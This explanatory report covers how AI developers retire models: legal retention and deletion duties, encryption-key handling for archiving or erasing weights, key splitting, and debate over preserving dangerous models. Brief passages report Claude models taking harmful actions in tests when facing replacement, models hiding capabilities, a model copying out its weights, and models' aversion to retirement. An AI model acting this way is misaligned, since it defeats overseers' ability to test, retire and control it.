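The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and the logs the system generates for at least six months. The provider of a model released in 2025 must therefore keep its documentation until 2035, even if the model is retired in 2027. Neither rule requires the provider to keep the weights, but a provider that destroys them can no longer rerun the model to check the documentation.

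Contracts usually require the provider to delete the customer's data when the service ends. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to delete or return it afterwards, as the customer chooses, unless EU or national law requires the company to keep it. Deletion clauses in contracts would rarely cover base weights. Whether they cover fine-tuned weights is less clear, because a contract may promise to delete "customer content" without saying whether that includes an adapter. The provider and customer should settle this in writing before the model is retired.

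The GDPR also lets individuals ask for the erasure of their personal data. This right clearly covers names and medical details in a fine-tuning dataset, but regulators disagree about whether it extends to model weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and must be judged case by case. It added that a regulator could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures were not enough. The Board's view has more authority, so deleting the dataset may not be enough.

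The right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal claims and for duties under EU or national law. An American court order is not, by itself, a duty under EU law. This may be why the parties to the OpenAI case left European data out of the continuing hold.

FTC orders apply most directly to weights. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had to delete the resulting models and algorithms, along with the photos of users who had closed their accounts. Orders against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 also covered algorithms made from the data at issue. Each order binds only the company it names. A provider under such an order would have to trace how it had used the data. It would have to delete the adapters if it had used the data only for fine-tuning, but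 if it had trained the base model on the data, the order might cover the base model, every adapter made from it, and perhaps a successor whose training started from one of its checkpoints.

If a provider has a duty to keep a file and a duty to delete it, its lawyers may have to ask the court or regulator to narrow one of them. Giving each customer's dataset its own data key can reduce these conflicts, because the provider can then preserve one dataset and delete the other 39. It can re-wrap the data keys of the preserved files under a separate hold key, which only the legal team can authorise anyone to use, and remove every other permission. This keeps the files as evidence while preventing engineers from training on them. A hold on a file also covers the keys that decrypt it, because keeping the encrypted file without its key doesn't count as preservation.

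### From shutdown to the final record

In step 4, the operations team stops every server that runs the model, including servers for customers with private arrangements. It should shut them down without waiting for their normal restarts, for the reasons given in the discussion of revocation delays. Error messages to customers should name the replacement model.

In step 5, the key administrator removes the permissions held by servers, training jobs, evaluation teams and partners, along with any grants. Someone then tries to load the model from an account that previously had access and checks that the KMS denies the request. If an unexpected program fails over the next few weeks, the inventory missed a dependency, and the administrator can restore access while the team deals with it.

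In step 6, the team moves files worth keeping to an archive key and files under a legal hold to a hold key. It then deletes the files nobody wants, including their backups, before destroying the old wrapping key. If it destroyed the key first, a mistake in the list would be permanent by the time anyone noticed that a file wouldn't open.

The record in step 7 should let someone who was not involved reconstruct what happened. It should include the inventory, the decision and reason for each item, the names of the people who approved it, the times of deletion, and the KMS log entries that show the key's destruction. It should also list what the team could not establish, such as whether a former partner deleted its copy. The record must not contain any keys. The audit team should store it where neither the storage administrator nor the key administrator can alter it, and keep it at least as long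 as the longest documentation duty requires.

### A worked case with 40 customers

Suppose a provider announces on 1 March 2027 that version 2 will replace version 1, a model with 1 trillion weights. Fine-tuning on version 2 opens the same day, and general service on version 1 will end on 1 September 2027. Forty customers have adapters for version 1, and the provider lets these run until 1 March 2028 so that the customers have time to fine-tune version 2 and compare the results. Ending all service on the same date, as OpenAI does, would be cheaper and simpler.

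Each customer has five encrypted files at the provider: a dataset, three intermediate checkpoints and an adapter. Every file has its own data key. For 20 customers, a single provider-owned key wraps all 100 data keys. The other 20 customers each use their own customer-managed key. A separate provider-owned key protects the base model, for a total of 22 wrapping keys.

The inventory shows the expected three encrypted copies of the final weights and 100 training checkpoints. Unexpectedly, it also shows that a researcher left an unencrypted 500 GB copy with 4-bit weights on an old cluster, and that the training team encrypted version 2's first ten checkpoints with version 1's key.

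The legal team reports that a publisher is suing over articles in the dataset of one customer, a news-summary company. That company relies on the provider-owned key, and all five of its files are now under a legal hold because of the suit. The team also reports that another customer, a bank with its own key, is ending its contract on 30 June 2027. The contract gives the provider 30 days to delete the bank's files.

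| Item | Decision | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights, three copies of 2 TB | Re-encrypt for the archive, then delete the old copies | New archive key |
| 100 training checkpoints, 1.4 PB | Delete in September 2027 | Base model's old key, later destroyed |
| Plaintext 4-bit copy | Delete immediately | None |
| Version 2's first ten checkpoints | Keep | Re-wrap under version 2's key |
| 95 files of 19 customers without their own keys | Delete once each customer has moved, by 31 March 2028 | Provider's adapter key, later destroyed |
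| Five files of the news-summary company | Keep until the hold ends | New hold key |
| 95 files of 19 customers with their own keys | Delete once each customer has moved, by 31 March 2028 | Each customer keeps its key |
| Five files of the bank | Delete by 30 July 2027 | The bank keeps its key |
| Technical documentation and retirement record | Keep for the required period | Outside the model's keys |

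The provider decides to keep the final weights because it may want to study or run the model again. It re-encrypts them with a new data key instead of only re-wrapping the old one, since every server that loaded version 1 has had the old key in memory. At 10 GB per second, re-encrypting 2 TB takes less than four minutes. The team checks the result against a hash from the original release, makes a second archive copy, and keeps the old copies for now because the servers still need them.

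The 100 checkpoints would cost more to keep than the final weights, and a leak would be more dangerous if they predate the model's safety training. Nothing on the dependency list needs them. A developer that wanted to study how the model's behaviour developed during training might reasonably save a few, but each would need the same protection as the final weights.

By 1 September, 31 customers have moved to version 2 or left. The other nine still use their adapters, so although version 1 is officially retired, its servers keep running and the base model's key stays active for six more months. When a customer confirms that its new model works, the provider asks whether the customer has its own copy of the dataset. If not, the customer can download it or have the provider transfer it to version 2's storage under a new key. The provider then deletes the customer's five old files.

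When a customer manages the key, the provider deletes the files and the wrapped data keys, including those in backups, and gives up its grants. It can't destroy the customer's key and doesn't need to. Deleting a file requires permission over the storage, not the key, so the provider can do this even if the bank has already revoked its key. The provider tells all 20 of these customers to check what else a key protects before destroying it, because some may have used the same key for their new adapter.

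On 1 March 2028, the last servers stop. The operations team waits an hour and five minutes for cached data keys to expire, and the key administrator removes all permissions to use the base model's key. The administrator then re-wraps the data keys of the ten version 2 checkpoints and the news-summary company's five files. The team opens one file from each group to check that the new keys work, and then erases the old wrapped copies.

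The administrator disables both of the provider's old keys for 30 days. During that time, the team deletes the old copies of the final weights and any remaining customer files. On 31 March, two approvers from different teams compare the list of deleted files with the inventory, and the legal team confirms that there are no new legal holds. The administrator then schedules both keys to be destroyed after a 30-day waiting period that ends on 30 April.

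Of the original 22 wrapping keys, two no longer exist and 20 remain with the customers. The provider has two new ones, one for the archive and one for the hold. It can't destroy the archived base weights until the publisher's lawsuit is over, even if it changes its mind about keeping them, because an expert witness who wanted to test the news-summary company's adapter would have to run it on version 1.

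## Keeping a retired model's weights readable for decades

The provider in the example above kept version 1's final weights encrypted under a new archive key. This is easy at first, but over 30 years the provider may change cloud companies and replace its whole security team. Anyone who wants to run version 1 in 2058 will need the 32-byte key that the provider stored in 2028.

### What developers have promised

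On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model it deploys "for significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons. Some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Some users value particular models. Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. And, "most speculatively", models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

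Anthropic's promise to store the weights doesn't commit it to keep serving the model. The company says it has to retire models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. It also promises to interview each model about its development and use and to keep the transcript with the weights, but it doesn't commit to acting on the answers.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available to paying users of claude.ai, and to developers on request, because many users and researchers found it unusually interesting. In its interview, the model expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish its weekly essays there for at least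 three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

Servers still have to read Opus 3's weights to run it, so staff would soon notice a missing key. They might not notice for years if nobody ran the model.

Anthropic has since changed the promise in two ways. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and commits Anthropic to trying to preserve weights even if the company ceases to exist. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, current in late November 2026, repeats the commitment and lists six models retired since Opus 3.

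Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps were more than he had seen from any other AI lab. The closest OpenAI has come is a social media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes as promising to keep GPT-4's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. The promise covers only one model and has no stated duration. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it didn't mention the weights.

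Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of an old model, Grok 2.5, and promised to release Grok 3's within six months, Jiang reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Musk repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Publishing the weights removes the need to preserve a decryption key, because anyone can keep a readable copy. It is also irreversible. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out that no single company can switch off a model whose weights are public.

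### Two ways to open the archive

Anthropic's commitment doesn't mention keys, but a company that encrypts its archive and promises to keep the weights has in effect also promised to keep at least one key to each model, because the weights can't be read without one.

An archive wrapping key is a KMS key that protects only archived models. Servers and training jobs have no permission to use it, and the key policy forbids its deletion, however long it goes unused. This arrangement protects against careless administrators but ties the archive to one cloud account. The company may lose the key if it closes the account or stops paying for it.

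The company can avoid this by wrapping the model's data key, *D*, twice:

*W*ₐ = Wrap(*A*, *D*)

*W*ᵣ = Wrap(*R*, *D*)

*A* is the archive key in the KMS, which staff use for routine work. *R* is a recovery key, which the company keeps offline and needs only if *A* is gone. The company should create *W*ᵣ with a published standard method so that ordinary software can decrypt it, because AWS KMS ciphertexts can be decrypted only with the KMS key that made them. *R* should be a symmetric key because quantum computers pose a risk to RSA.

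The encrypted file needs offline backups too, preferably in several places. Because each segment of the file has its own tag, staff can tell which segments are damaged and replace them from another copy. If two copies of a 2 TB file in 64 MiB segments each have ten damaged segments in random places, the chance that any segment is damaged in both is about 0.3%. Damage to even a few bytes of the wrapped data key would make the whole file unreadable, but the key is small enough to store in dozens of places.

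Decrypted weights are still only numbers, so the archive should include the code that runs the model, a description of the file format, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes.

### Splitting the recovery key

If one person keeps the key, a single fire or theft could destroy or expose it. Giving full copies to five people protects against fire but gives a thief five targets. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this trade-off by dividing the key into *n* shares, any *m* of which can restore it.

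For a 3-of-5 split, the company picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *R* + *ax* + *bx*²

Holder 1 gets *f*(1), holder 2 gets *f*(2), and so on. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number larger than any possible key.

Take a toy example with the prime 101, *R* = 42, *a* = 7 and *b* = 13. The five shares are 62, 7, 79, 76 and 99. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating

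3 × 62 − 3 × 7 + 79 = 244

which leaves a remainder of 42. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone learn nothing, because for every possible key from 0 to 100 there is exactly one formula that fits their two shares. A faster computer doesn't help them, and neither does a quantum computer.

The table assumes that *R* is the only remaining key to the archive.

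| What happens | Can the company restore the key? | Can anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Two holders lose their shares | Yes, if the other three all help | No |
| Three holders lose their shares | No | No |
| Two holders collude | Yes, with the other three | No |
| Three holders collude and refuse to help | No | Yes |
| One holder loses a share and two refuse to help | No | No |

A 3-of-5 key split survives two lost shares or two hostile holders. It is easy to overlook that one lost share combined with two refusals leaves only two usable shares, too few to recover the key.

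To compare the risks, suppose that over ten years each holder has a 20% chance of losing a share and a 5% chance of letting a thief copy it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 20% | 5% |
| Five holders with full copies | 0.03% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All five needed | 67% | 0.00003% |

A 5.8% chance of losing a model is still high, but most of it comes from lost shares that build up unnoticed. If every holder confirms each year that their share is intact, and the company replaces missing shares immediately, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Holders can check a share without showing it to anyone by comparing its hash with one recorded at the start.

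These figures also depend on the holders being independent. Five executives in one building could lose their shares in the same fire, and one court could order all of them to hand the shares over.

Over decades, a thief might collect three shares one at a time. The company can prevent this by adding to *f* a new random formula that equals zero at *x* = 0, which changes every share but not *R*. A share stolen before the change can't be combined with one stolen after it, provided the holders have erased their old shares.

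The key is most exposed during a restoration, when three shares come together and *R* exists in full. The shares should be combined inside an HSM so that nobody in the room sees the key. If a holder supplies a false share, the resulting key will be wrong and the integrity check on *W*ᵣ will fail. A fourth holder can then help work out whose share was false.

### Testing and renewing the archive

Opening a model with the archive key shows nothing about the recovery key. A company might test *A* every year and restore *R* from its shares every five years, since each restoration carries some risk. For the longer test, staff would:

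1. restore *R* and use it to unwrap *D*;
2. decrypt the whole file on a machine with no network connection;
3. compare the result with a hash recorded when the company released the model;
4. run the model on saved prompts and compare its answers with the original ones;
5. erase the plaintext and the keys from the test machine.

Step 4 is the most likely to fail after 20 years, because the old code may not run on new accelerators. Small differences in the answers may only mean that the new hardware rounds numbers differently.

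Cryptographic algorithms can also weaken over time. If only the method that wraps the data key weakens, the company can re-wrap *D*, as it would after the theft of a wrapping key. If AES weakens, the company has to re-encrypt the file with a new algorithm and replace every offline backup, which means visiting each storage site. Because drives and tapes wear out, it makes sense to review the encryption whenever staff replace them.

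The number of keys also grows as models are retired. Anthropic retired at least seven models between January and November 2026, and at that rate a company would have more than 200 retired models after 30 years. If one recovery key protected them all, anyone who stole it could open the whole archive. Using a separate key for each model would mean safeguarding over 1,000 key shares. One recovery key for each year's retirements is a reasonable compromise, with 150 shares in total and about seven models exposed if a key is stolen.

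### When the key exists only inside one machine

RAND's level 4 confines keys to the trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs the model, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep the weights. A machine with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting 30.

Several TEEs could hold the key and pass it to replacements after checking their attestation. The key would then survive individual TEE failures, but the archive would depend on the chip maker. If the maker goes out of business or drops support for the old hardware, new machines may not be able to get the key.

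A separate recovery key solves the problem. The TEE can generate *R*, wrap *D* with it, split *R* into five shares and encrypt each share for a different holder. *R* then exists in full outside protected hardware only if the holders restore it. With yearly checks, the chance of losing the model over ten years falls from 40% to well below 1%.

This arrangement falls short of level 4 and gives a thief a second way to get the key. Instead of defeating the hardware, the thief can bribe or deceive three holders. If an attack on the hardware has a 1% chance of succeeding over ten years, adding the holders raises the total risk to about 1.1%. That increase is acceptable for a company that has promised to keep its models. But even an extra 0.1 percentage points might be too much for a model that could be used to kill many people if stolen, and some critics doubt that a company should keep such a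 model at all.

### Whether to keep a dangerous model

Häggström's *On model weight preservation* accepts that Anthropic's reasons make a considerable case for keeping weights, but argues that the company should not have promised to keep them. Safety tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do, and users have often discovered new abilities months after a release. If a widely used model turned out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly. If it also kept the weights, outsiders might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in a severe enough case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise because such a case is plausible.

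Häggström also rejects the argument that preservation makes models less likely to resist being shut down. He argues that a company should not have built an AI if it needs a policy to avoid provoking it.

Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), quoting Axios, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. The promise covers any model in significant internal use, released or not, so Anthropic may have committed itself to keeping some of the models it considers too dangerous to release.

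The exception for extreme cases would allow Anthropic to delete a model's weights. Anthropic's only example is a legal duty to delete, but a model that could cause mass deaths would surely qualify. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation*, a blog post about the welfare of AI systems, calls Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". It considers the counterargument that an unconditional promise would help companies make deals with misaligned AIs, and replies that nobody would believe such a promise.

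The best argument for keeping a dangerous model is that researchers may need it to learn how it became dangerous. A commenter on Häggström's post suggests keeping the weights in an offline, high-security facility for a limited time and then deleting them. Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of *On model weight preservation*, compares such storage to keeping smallpox samples and proposes etching the encrypted weights on quartz glass and burying them under heavy stone. A reply warns that someone might still steal and decrypt them.

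Splitting the key makes this middle course more practical. A thief would need both the offline file and enough shares to rebuild the key, and a model trying to copy itself could not reach either over a network. The company can also choose how many shares to create and how many are needed, which sets the balance between preserving the weights and being able to delete them. If the company has destroyed every other key to the model, the holders can make the weights permanently unreadable by destroying enough of their shares.

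| Split | Holders needed to restore the key | Holders needed to destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three of five key shares to decrypt the weights is sensible for an ordinary model. For a dangerous one, requiring four is better, because it makes theft harder and lets any two worried holders make the weights unreadable by destroying their shares. Cryptography can't enforce a deletion date, so the holders have to destroy their shares on that date, and nobody can prove that they kept no copies.

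Splitting the key among several holders doesn't fully answer Häggström's objection. A government might be able to compel enough of them, and researchers who study the model have to decrypt it, which exposes it again. Anthropic defends preservation as a way to avoid irreversibly losing options, but theft is irreversible too. Deletion is the safer choice if the model would remain uniquely dangerous for a long time. If other developers are likely to build equally capable models within two years, deleting it achieves little, and keeping it for research is easier to defend.

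### Whether stored weights help the model

The welfare argument for preservation is weaker than the research argument. The post on Meditations on Digital Minds compares keeping weights to keeping a person's DNA. If scientists used your DNA to create happy people after your death, you would not have survived. Unlike DNA, weights record a model's psychology, but the post argues that this makes no difference, because an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy wouldn't help you survive either.

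The post then discusses what could have interests. One candidate is the model running on a particular piece of hardware, and another is a single conversation, which may move between machines. Storing the weights as a file seems to keep neither going. Preserving all the hardware might, but it would be far more expensive. The post cites estimates from three chatbots that storing one copy of a model costs under $100 a year, and that keeping all its hardware would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much. These are rough guesses, but the gap is so large that preserving the hardware would still cost far more even if they were badly wrong.

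Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, object to retiring a model even when the company keeps the weights. They write for Anima Labs, a research group that campaigns for continued access to old models. They think a model's relationships with its users also matter, and that these end when service stops and don't simply resume later. They add that being able to bring a model back is not the same as doing so.

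Evidence about what models prefer is hard to interpret. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay for Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models show strong aversion to retirement and newer ones show much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, but training might simply have changed what they say. Models' answers also depend on the interviewer. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it, but Mowshowitz quotes users who got far more distressed answers, and he doubts that either version is the "real" one.

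The case for archiving weights doesn't depend on settling the welfare argument. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, dismisses that argument as "bizarre science fiction" but fully supports archiving weights. For most models, the value to researchers easily justifies the small cost of storage.

### If the company is sold or fails

Anthropic's 2025 promise to preserve model weights lasts at least for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". If a buyer kept Anthropic as a subsidiary, the promise would presumably continue. If the buyer absorbed it completely, or it went bankrupt, the minimum period would end, and only the later undertaking to try to preserve the weights would remain. Anthropic did not name a custodian or say who would pay in either statement. In a bankruptcy, the weights might be among the company's most valuable assets, and creditors might want to sell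 them. A public promise may not stop them, so the company would need binding contracts with custodians well before it got into trouble.

Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to having others take over the weights until they are safe to release. Tessera and Janus propose a non-profit foundation, and say that Anima Labs and another group, Upward Spiral, have publicly offered to help form one. They want the foundation to run old models as well as store them. Running them would require much more trust, because the foundation's servers would have to decrypt the weights, and splitting the recovery key would no longer limit what the foundation could do.

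For storage alone, a company could divide a 3-of-5 key like this:

| Holder | Shares |
|---|---|
| The company, in two separate departments | 2 |
| A commercial escrow firm | 1 |
| A non-profit foundation | 1 |
| A national library or archive | 1 |

If the company loses its archive key, it needs one outsider's help to restore *R*. A buyer who takes over the company's two shares also needs an outsider's help, so the outsiders can insist that the buyer accept the promise first. The buyer must also accept the promise before getting the archive key, or it could bypass the outsiders. If the company disappears along with its shares, the three outsiders can still restore *R*, but only if all three have kept their shares. They should then issue new shares immediately.

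The three outsiders could also collude while the company is still in business. To guard against this, the company can leave the encrypted file with a separate storage firm, paid years in advance, which releases it only after a sale or bankruptcy that meets agreed conditions. Until then, the people holding key shares have no file to decrypt. The storage firm can't decrypt it either, because it has no key.

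The outsiders who hold the key could publish the weights once the model's trade secrets are worthless and its abilities are no longer dangerous. Historians could then read the weights without the key, and the outsiders could stop guarding it.

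## Deleting weights and data by destroying keys

A developer that decides not to archive a model has to make every copy unreadable. Cryptographic erasure does this by destroying the keys and leaving the encrypted files where they are. If one data key encrypts the 2 TB model from the earlier examples, the developer only has to destroy 32 bytes, which takes a fraction of a second once any waiting period is over.

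The main US guideline on deleting stored data is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88). Revision 2, published on 26 September 2025, replaced the 2014 edition. It defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a method that stops someone who buys a used disk may not stop an intelligence agency.

### The conditions

BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, summarises the conditions in the final text. All the sensitive data must be encrypted, because plaintext has to be erased by some other method. The encryption must offer at least 128 bits of security, which means that breaking it would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The owner must also destroy every related key, including wrapping keys and any key used to derive others.

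Destroying a key may not erase data that was stored before it was encrypted. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) advise against cryptographic erasure if someone turned encryption on after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. A program that encrypts an existing file usually writes a new version, and the old plaintext can stay on the disk until something overwrites it. A developer that introduced encryption halfway through a training run therefore can't rely on destroying keys to erase the early checkpoints, even if it encrypted them later.

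AES-256 easily meets the 128-bit minimum, but the draft also covers how unpredictable the key was when it was generated. If a faulty random number generator could produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, an attacker testing a billion a second would find the right one in at most about 18 minutes, even if the original key had been destroyed.

The method that wraps the data key must be strong too. If the owner used RSA, destroying the private key may keep the data unreadable only until someone has a quantum computer that can recalculate that key, so the owner should also delete every wrapped data key it can find.

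A destroyed key can also be recovered if it was derived from a master key. A program that calculates each file's key from the master key and the file's name can calculate it again. To erase one file, the owner has to destroy the master key, which erases all the other files as well.

To destroy the key, the final text relies on zeroization, a procedure from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The draft's examples are overwriting the key with zeros, ones or random data.

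### When the key is outside the storage device

The simplest case in the draft is a self-encrypting drive, which stores its own key and can erase it on command. In a cloud, the wrapping key is normally in a KMS, away from the disks that hold the files. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that someone could later recover the data using a key kept outside the device, such as a backup copy. In such cases, they accept cryptographic erasure only if the organisation is confident about how and where the keys were stored and managed.

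NIST says the final text clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". BitRaser reports that the text still warns that the method may be unsuitable if someone has backed up the keys, escrowed them or stored them externally.

This warning is best read as allowing an external key if the owner can account for every copy of it. A stricter reading would rule out cryptographic erasure for most models in a cloud, yet the draft also says that this may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical disks. A wrapping key that an HSM generated and never exported may be easier to account for than a drive's key, if the drive's owner once saved a recovery file.

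Who holds the key determines what the customer has to check. Only the provider can destroy a provider-owned key, and the customer has to trust that it did. The customer can order the destruction of a customer-managed key, but the provider still has to clear its own backups. A customer who imported a key must also destroy the original. If the key never left the customer's own key manager, the main concern is the customer's own backups.

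In *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA advise customers to ask cloud companies whether deleted keys can be recovered, and for how long. Customers should ask before uploading anything, while they can still choose another service.

### Testing the argument on model files

The argument for cryptographic erasure has four premises:

1. Every remaining copy of the file is encrypted.
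2. Nobody can decrypt it without the data key.
3. Nobody has the data key in plaintext.
4. Nobody can unwrap the data key.

If all four conditions are true, nobody can read the file. The fourth is hard to satisfy because the owner may have wrapped the data key, *D*, under several keys, as with an archive that has a recovery key. For every wrapping key, the owner has to destroy either all copies of that key or all copies of *D* wrapped under it.

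| What is left over | Premise that fails | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext copy on a researcher's server | 1 | Find it and sanitise the disk |
| Export made before encryption began | 1 | Find whoever received it |
| Data key in a server's cache | 3 | Stop the server and clear its memory |
| Wrapping key in a KMS backup | 4 | Wait for the backup to expire, or have it destroyed |
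| Checkpoint copied under another key | 3 or 4 | Destroy that key too, or delete the copy |

An export made before encryption began is harder to trace than most plaintext copies. If a training team sent weights to a partner in January and began encrypting them in February, the KMS log has no record of the January transfer. The owner would have to search network records and old emails, or ask the people involved.

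A cached data key is usually a temporary problem because it disappears when the cache expires or the server stops, unless a copy was saved in a crash report or by a dishonest employee. As with revocation, the owner also has to stop any server that still has the weights in memory.

KMS backups can keep a key recoverable after its deletion date. If a service destroys a key on 1 March but keeps backups for 90 days, someone who can restore those backups could recover the key until 30 May.

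If someone copied a checkpoint by decrypting it and encrypting it again with a new data key, only the new copy survives. If they instead re-wrapped *D* under a partner's key, the partner can open every encrypted copy of that checkpoint, including backups the owner believes it has erased.

On Bedrock, AWS encrypts copied models with a key AWS owns unless the customer chooses another. A hospital that destroys its own key may therefore leave behind a working copy encrypted with a key it can't see. Copying a model also uses the hospital's key, so that key's log is a good place to start looking for copies.

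Someone else may also have had the key before the owner stored any data. According to BitRaser's summary of a recommended practice from the engineering body IEEE, a new owner of encrypted storage may generate new keys to invalidate any that the vendor supplied.

### Choosing what to erase

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints, each 14 TB, and wants to keep five and erase the rest. If all 100 share one key, the developer can erase either all of them or none by destroying keys. To choose which checkpoints to erase, the developer needs a separate data key and a separate wrapping key for each one.

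| Keys | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| One data key for all 100 | Re-encrypt the five (70 TB, about two hours at 10 GB per second), then destroy the old data key and its wrapping key |
| A data key for each, under one wrapping key | Re-wrap five data keys (half a second), then destroy the old wrapping key |
| A data key and a wrapping key for each | Destroy 95 wrapping keys |

Destroying a shared wrapping key is more reliable than deleting the 95 wrapped data keys. The wrapped keys are normally stored beside the files and copied into the same backups, so finding them all is as hard as finding the files. The wrapping key is stored in far fewer places.

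Re-wrapping the remaining keys works well once but becomes awkward if the developer deletes checkpoints one at a time. Deleting all 100 this way would take 4,950 re-wraps. At a tenth of a second each, they would take only about eight minutes, but each round makes the wrapped keys in offline backups useless, and someone has to replace them. It is easier to give a separate wrapping key to each group of files that the developer expects to delete together, such as one customer's files or a month's checkpoints.

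Some drives can erase data in much smaller units. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) describes Key Per I/O, a feature that lets each write command use a different key. An operator can encrypt each person's file under its own key and destroy that key when the person asks for erasure. A separate key management appliance stores the keys, and the drive does not retain them after it loses power. A dataset about 10,000 patients would need 10,000 keys. If these were all derived from one master key, anyone who held it could recreate a destroyed key.

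Selective erasure also fails if data has moved outside the area that the key protects. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitizing the whole device where possible, because sensitive data may have spilled over in this way. Training software can easily move the patients' records like this, for example by shuffling them all into one large file under a single key. They still consider selective erasure reasonable when one customer leaves a shared drive and the operator has to keep the other customers' data.

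Erasing a whole drive may soon involve destroying several keys too. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 standard for XTS-AES, the encryption method in most self-encrypting drives, recommends encrypting at most 1 TiB under one key. A 14 TB drive that followed this advice would need 13 keys, and an operator would have to check that the erase command destroyed all of them.

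### What remains in the weights

Destroying the key to a fine-tuning dataset makes the dataset unreadable but doesn't change the model trained on it. If the hospital's model has memorised part of a patient's record, which AWS warns can happen, it can still produce that part.

The size of an adapter doesn't rule this out. At the earlier ratio of 1/256, an adapter for the 2 TB model takes up 7.8 GB, enough space for several thousand books as plain text. Adapters store text less efficiently than text files do, but a single patient's record is tiny compared with 7.8 GB.

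Using keys that each cover less data doesn't help either. The hospital could encrypt 10,000 patients' records under 10,000 keys, but training combines the records into one adapter. A patient's record may slightly change a great many weights, so no part of the adapter belongs to that patient alone. Encrypting each tensor under its own key wouldn't separate one patient's influence from the others'.

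If the hospital follows AWS's advice to retrain without the confidential data, the order of the steps matters:

1. The hospital removes the patient's record from the dataset.
2. It fine-tunes the original base model again. Continuing from the old adapter could carry over what that adapter had memorised.
3. It checks that the new model works.
4. It destroys the keys to the old dataset, the old adapter and the old checkpoints.

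If the hospital destroys the dataset's key first, it can't do step 1 unless it has another copy. It also loses the best way to test what the old model has memorized, which is to give the model the first half of a record and compare its output with the second half. Even with the record, a mismatch proves little, because a different prompt might produce the missing text.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can copy data into another model. Suppose a provider trains a smaller model on a million of version 1's answers, then destroys every key to version 1. The student still works because it has its own weights and key. If some of the answers included a patient's details, the student may have learned them, and the file of answers is another copy that the provider has to deal with.

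A provider that erases a model because of a dangerous ability, such as designing weapons, also has to test any students (models trained on its outputs) for that ability. The provider can't erase students that outsiders trained by querying the model before it was withdrawn, and may not know they exist.

To find the models it does control, the provider needs a record of which dataset produced each adapter, which model produced each set of answers, and which later models were trained on those answers or started from an old checkpoint. This record would also help the provider comply with an FTC order like those described earlier. Destroying a key erases only one of the items listed in the record, so the provider has to decide separately what to do with each item derived from it.

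### Overwriting files and destroying disks

Overwriting replaces the stored data with zeros or other harmless values. People used to repeat this as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against multiple passes because they add very little protection.

Overwriting works poorly on flash memory, which most fast storage uses. In the draft's example, a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space offers the user 900 GB and reserves the rest for speed and durability. The drive moves data around internally, so old data may remain in the reserved 124 GB, which ordinary software can't reach. KillDisk, which sells overwriting software, acknowledges that the final text notes this limitation. On such drives, ordinary overwriting doesn't meet NIST's "purge" standard, which requires resistance to state-of-the-art laboratory methods, but cryptographic erasure can.

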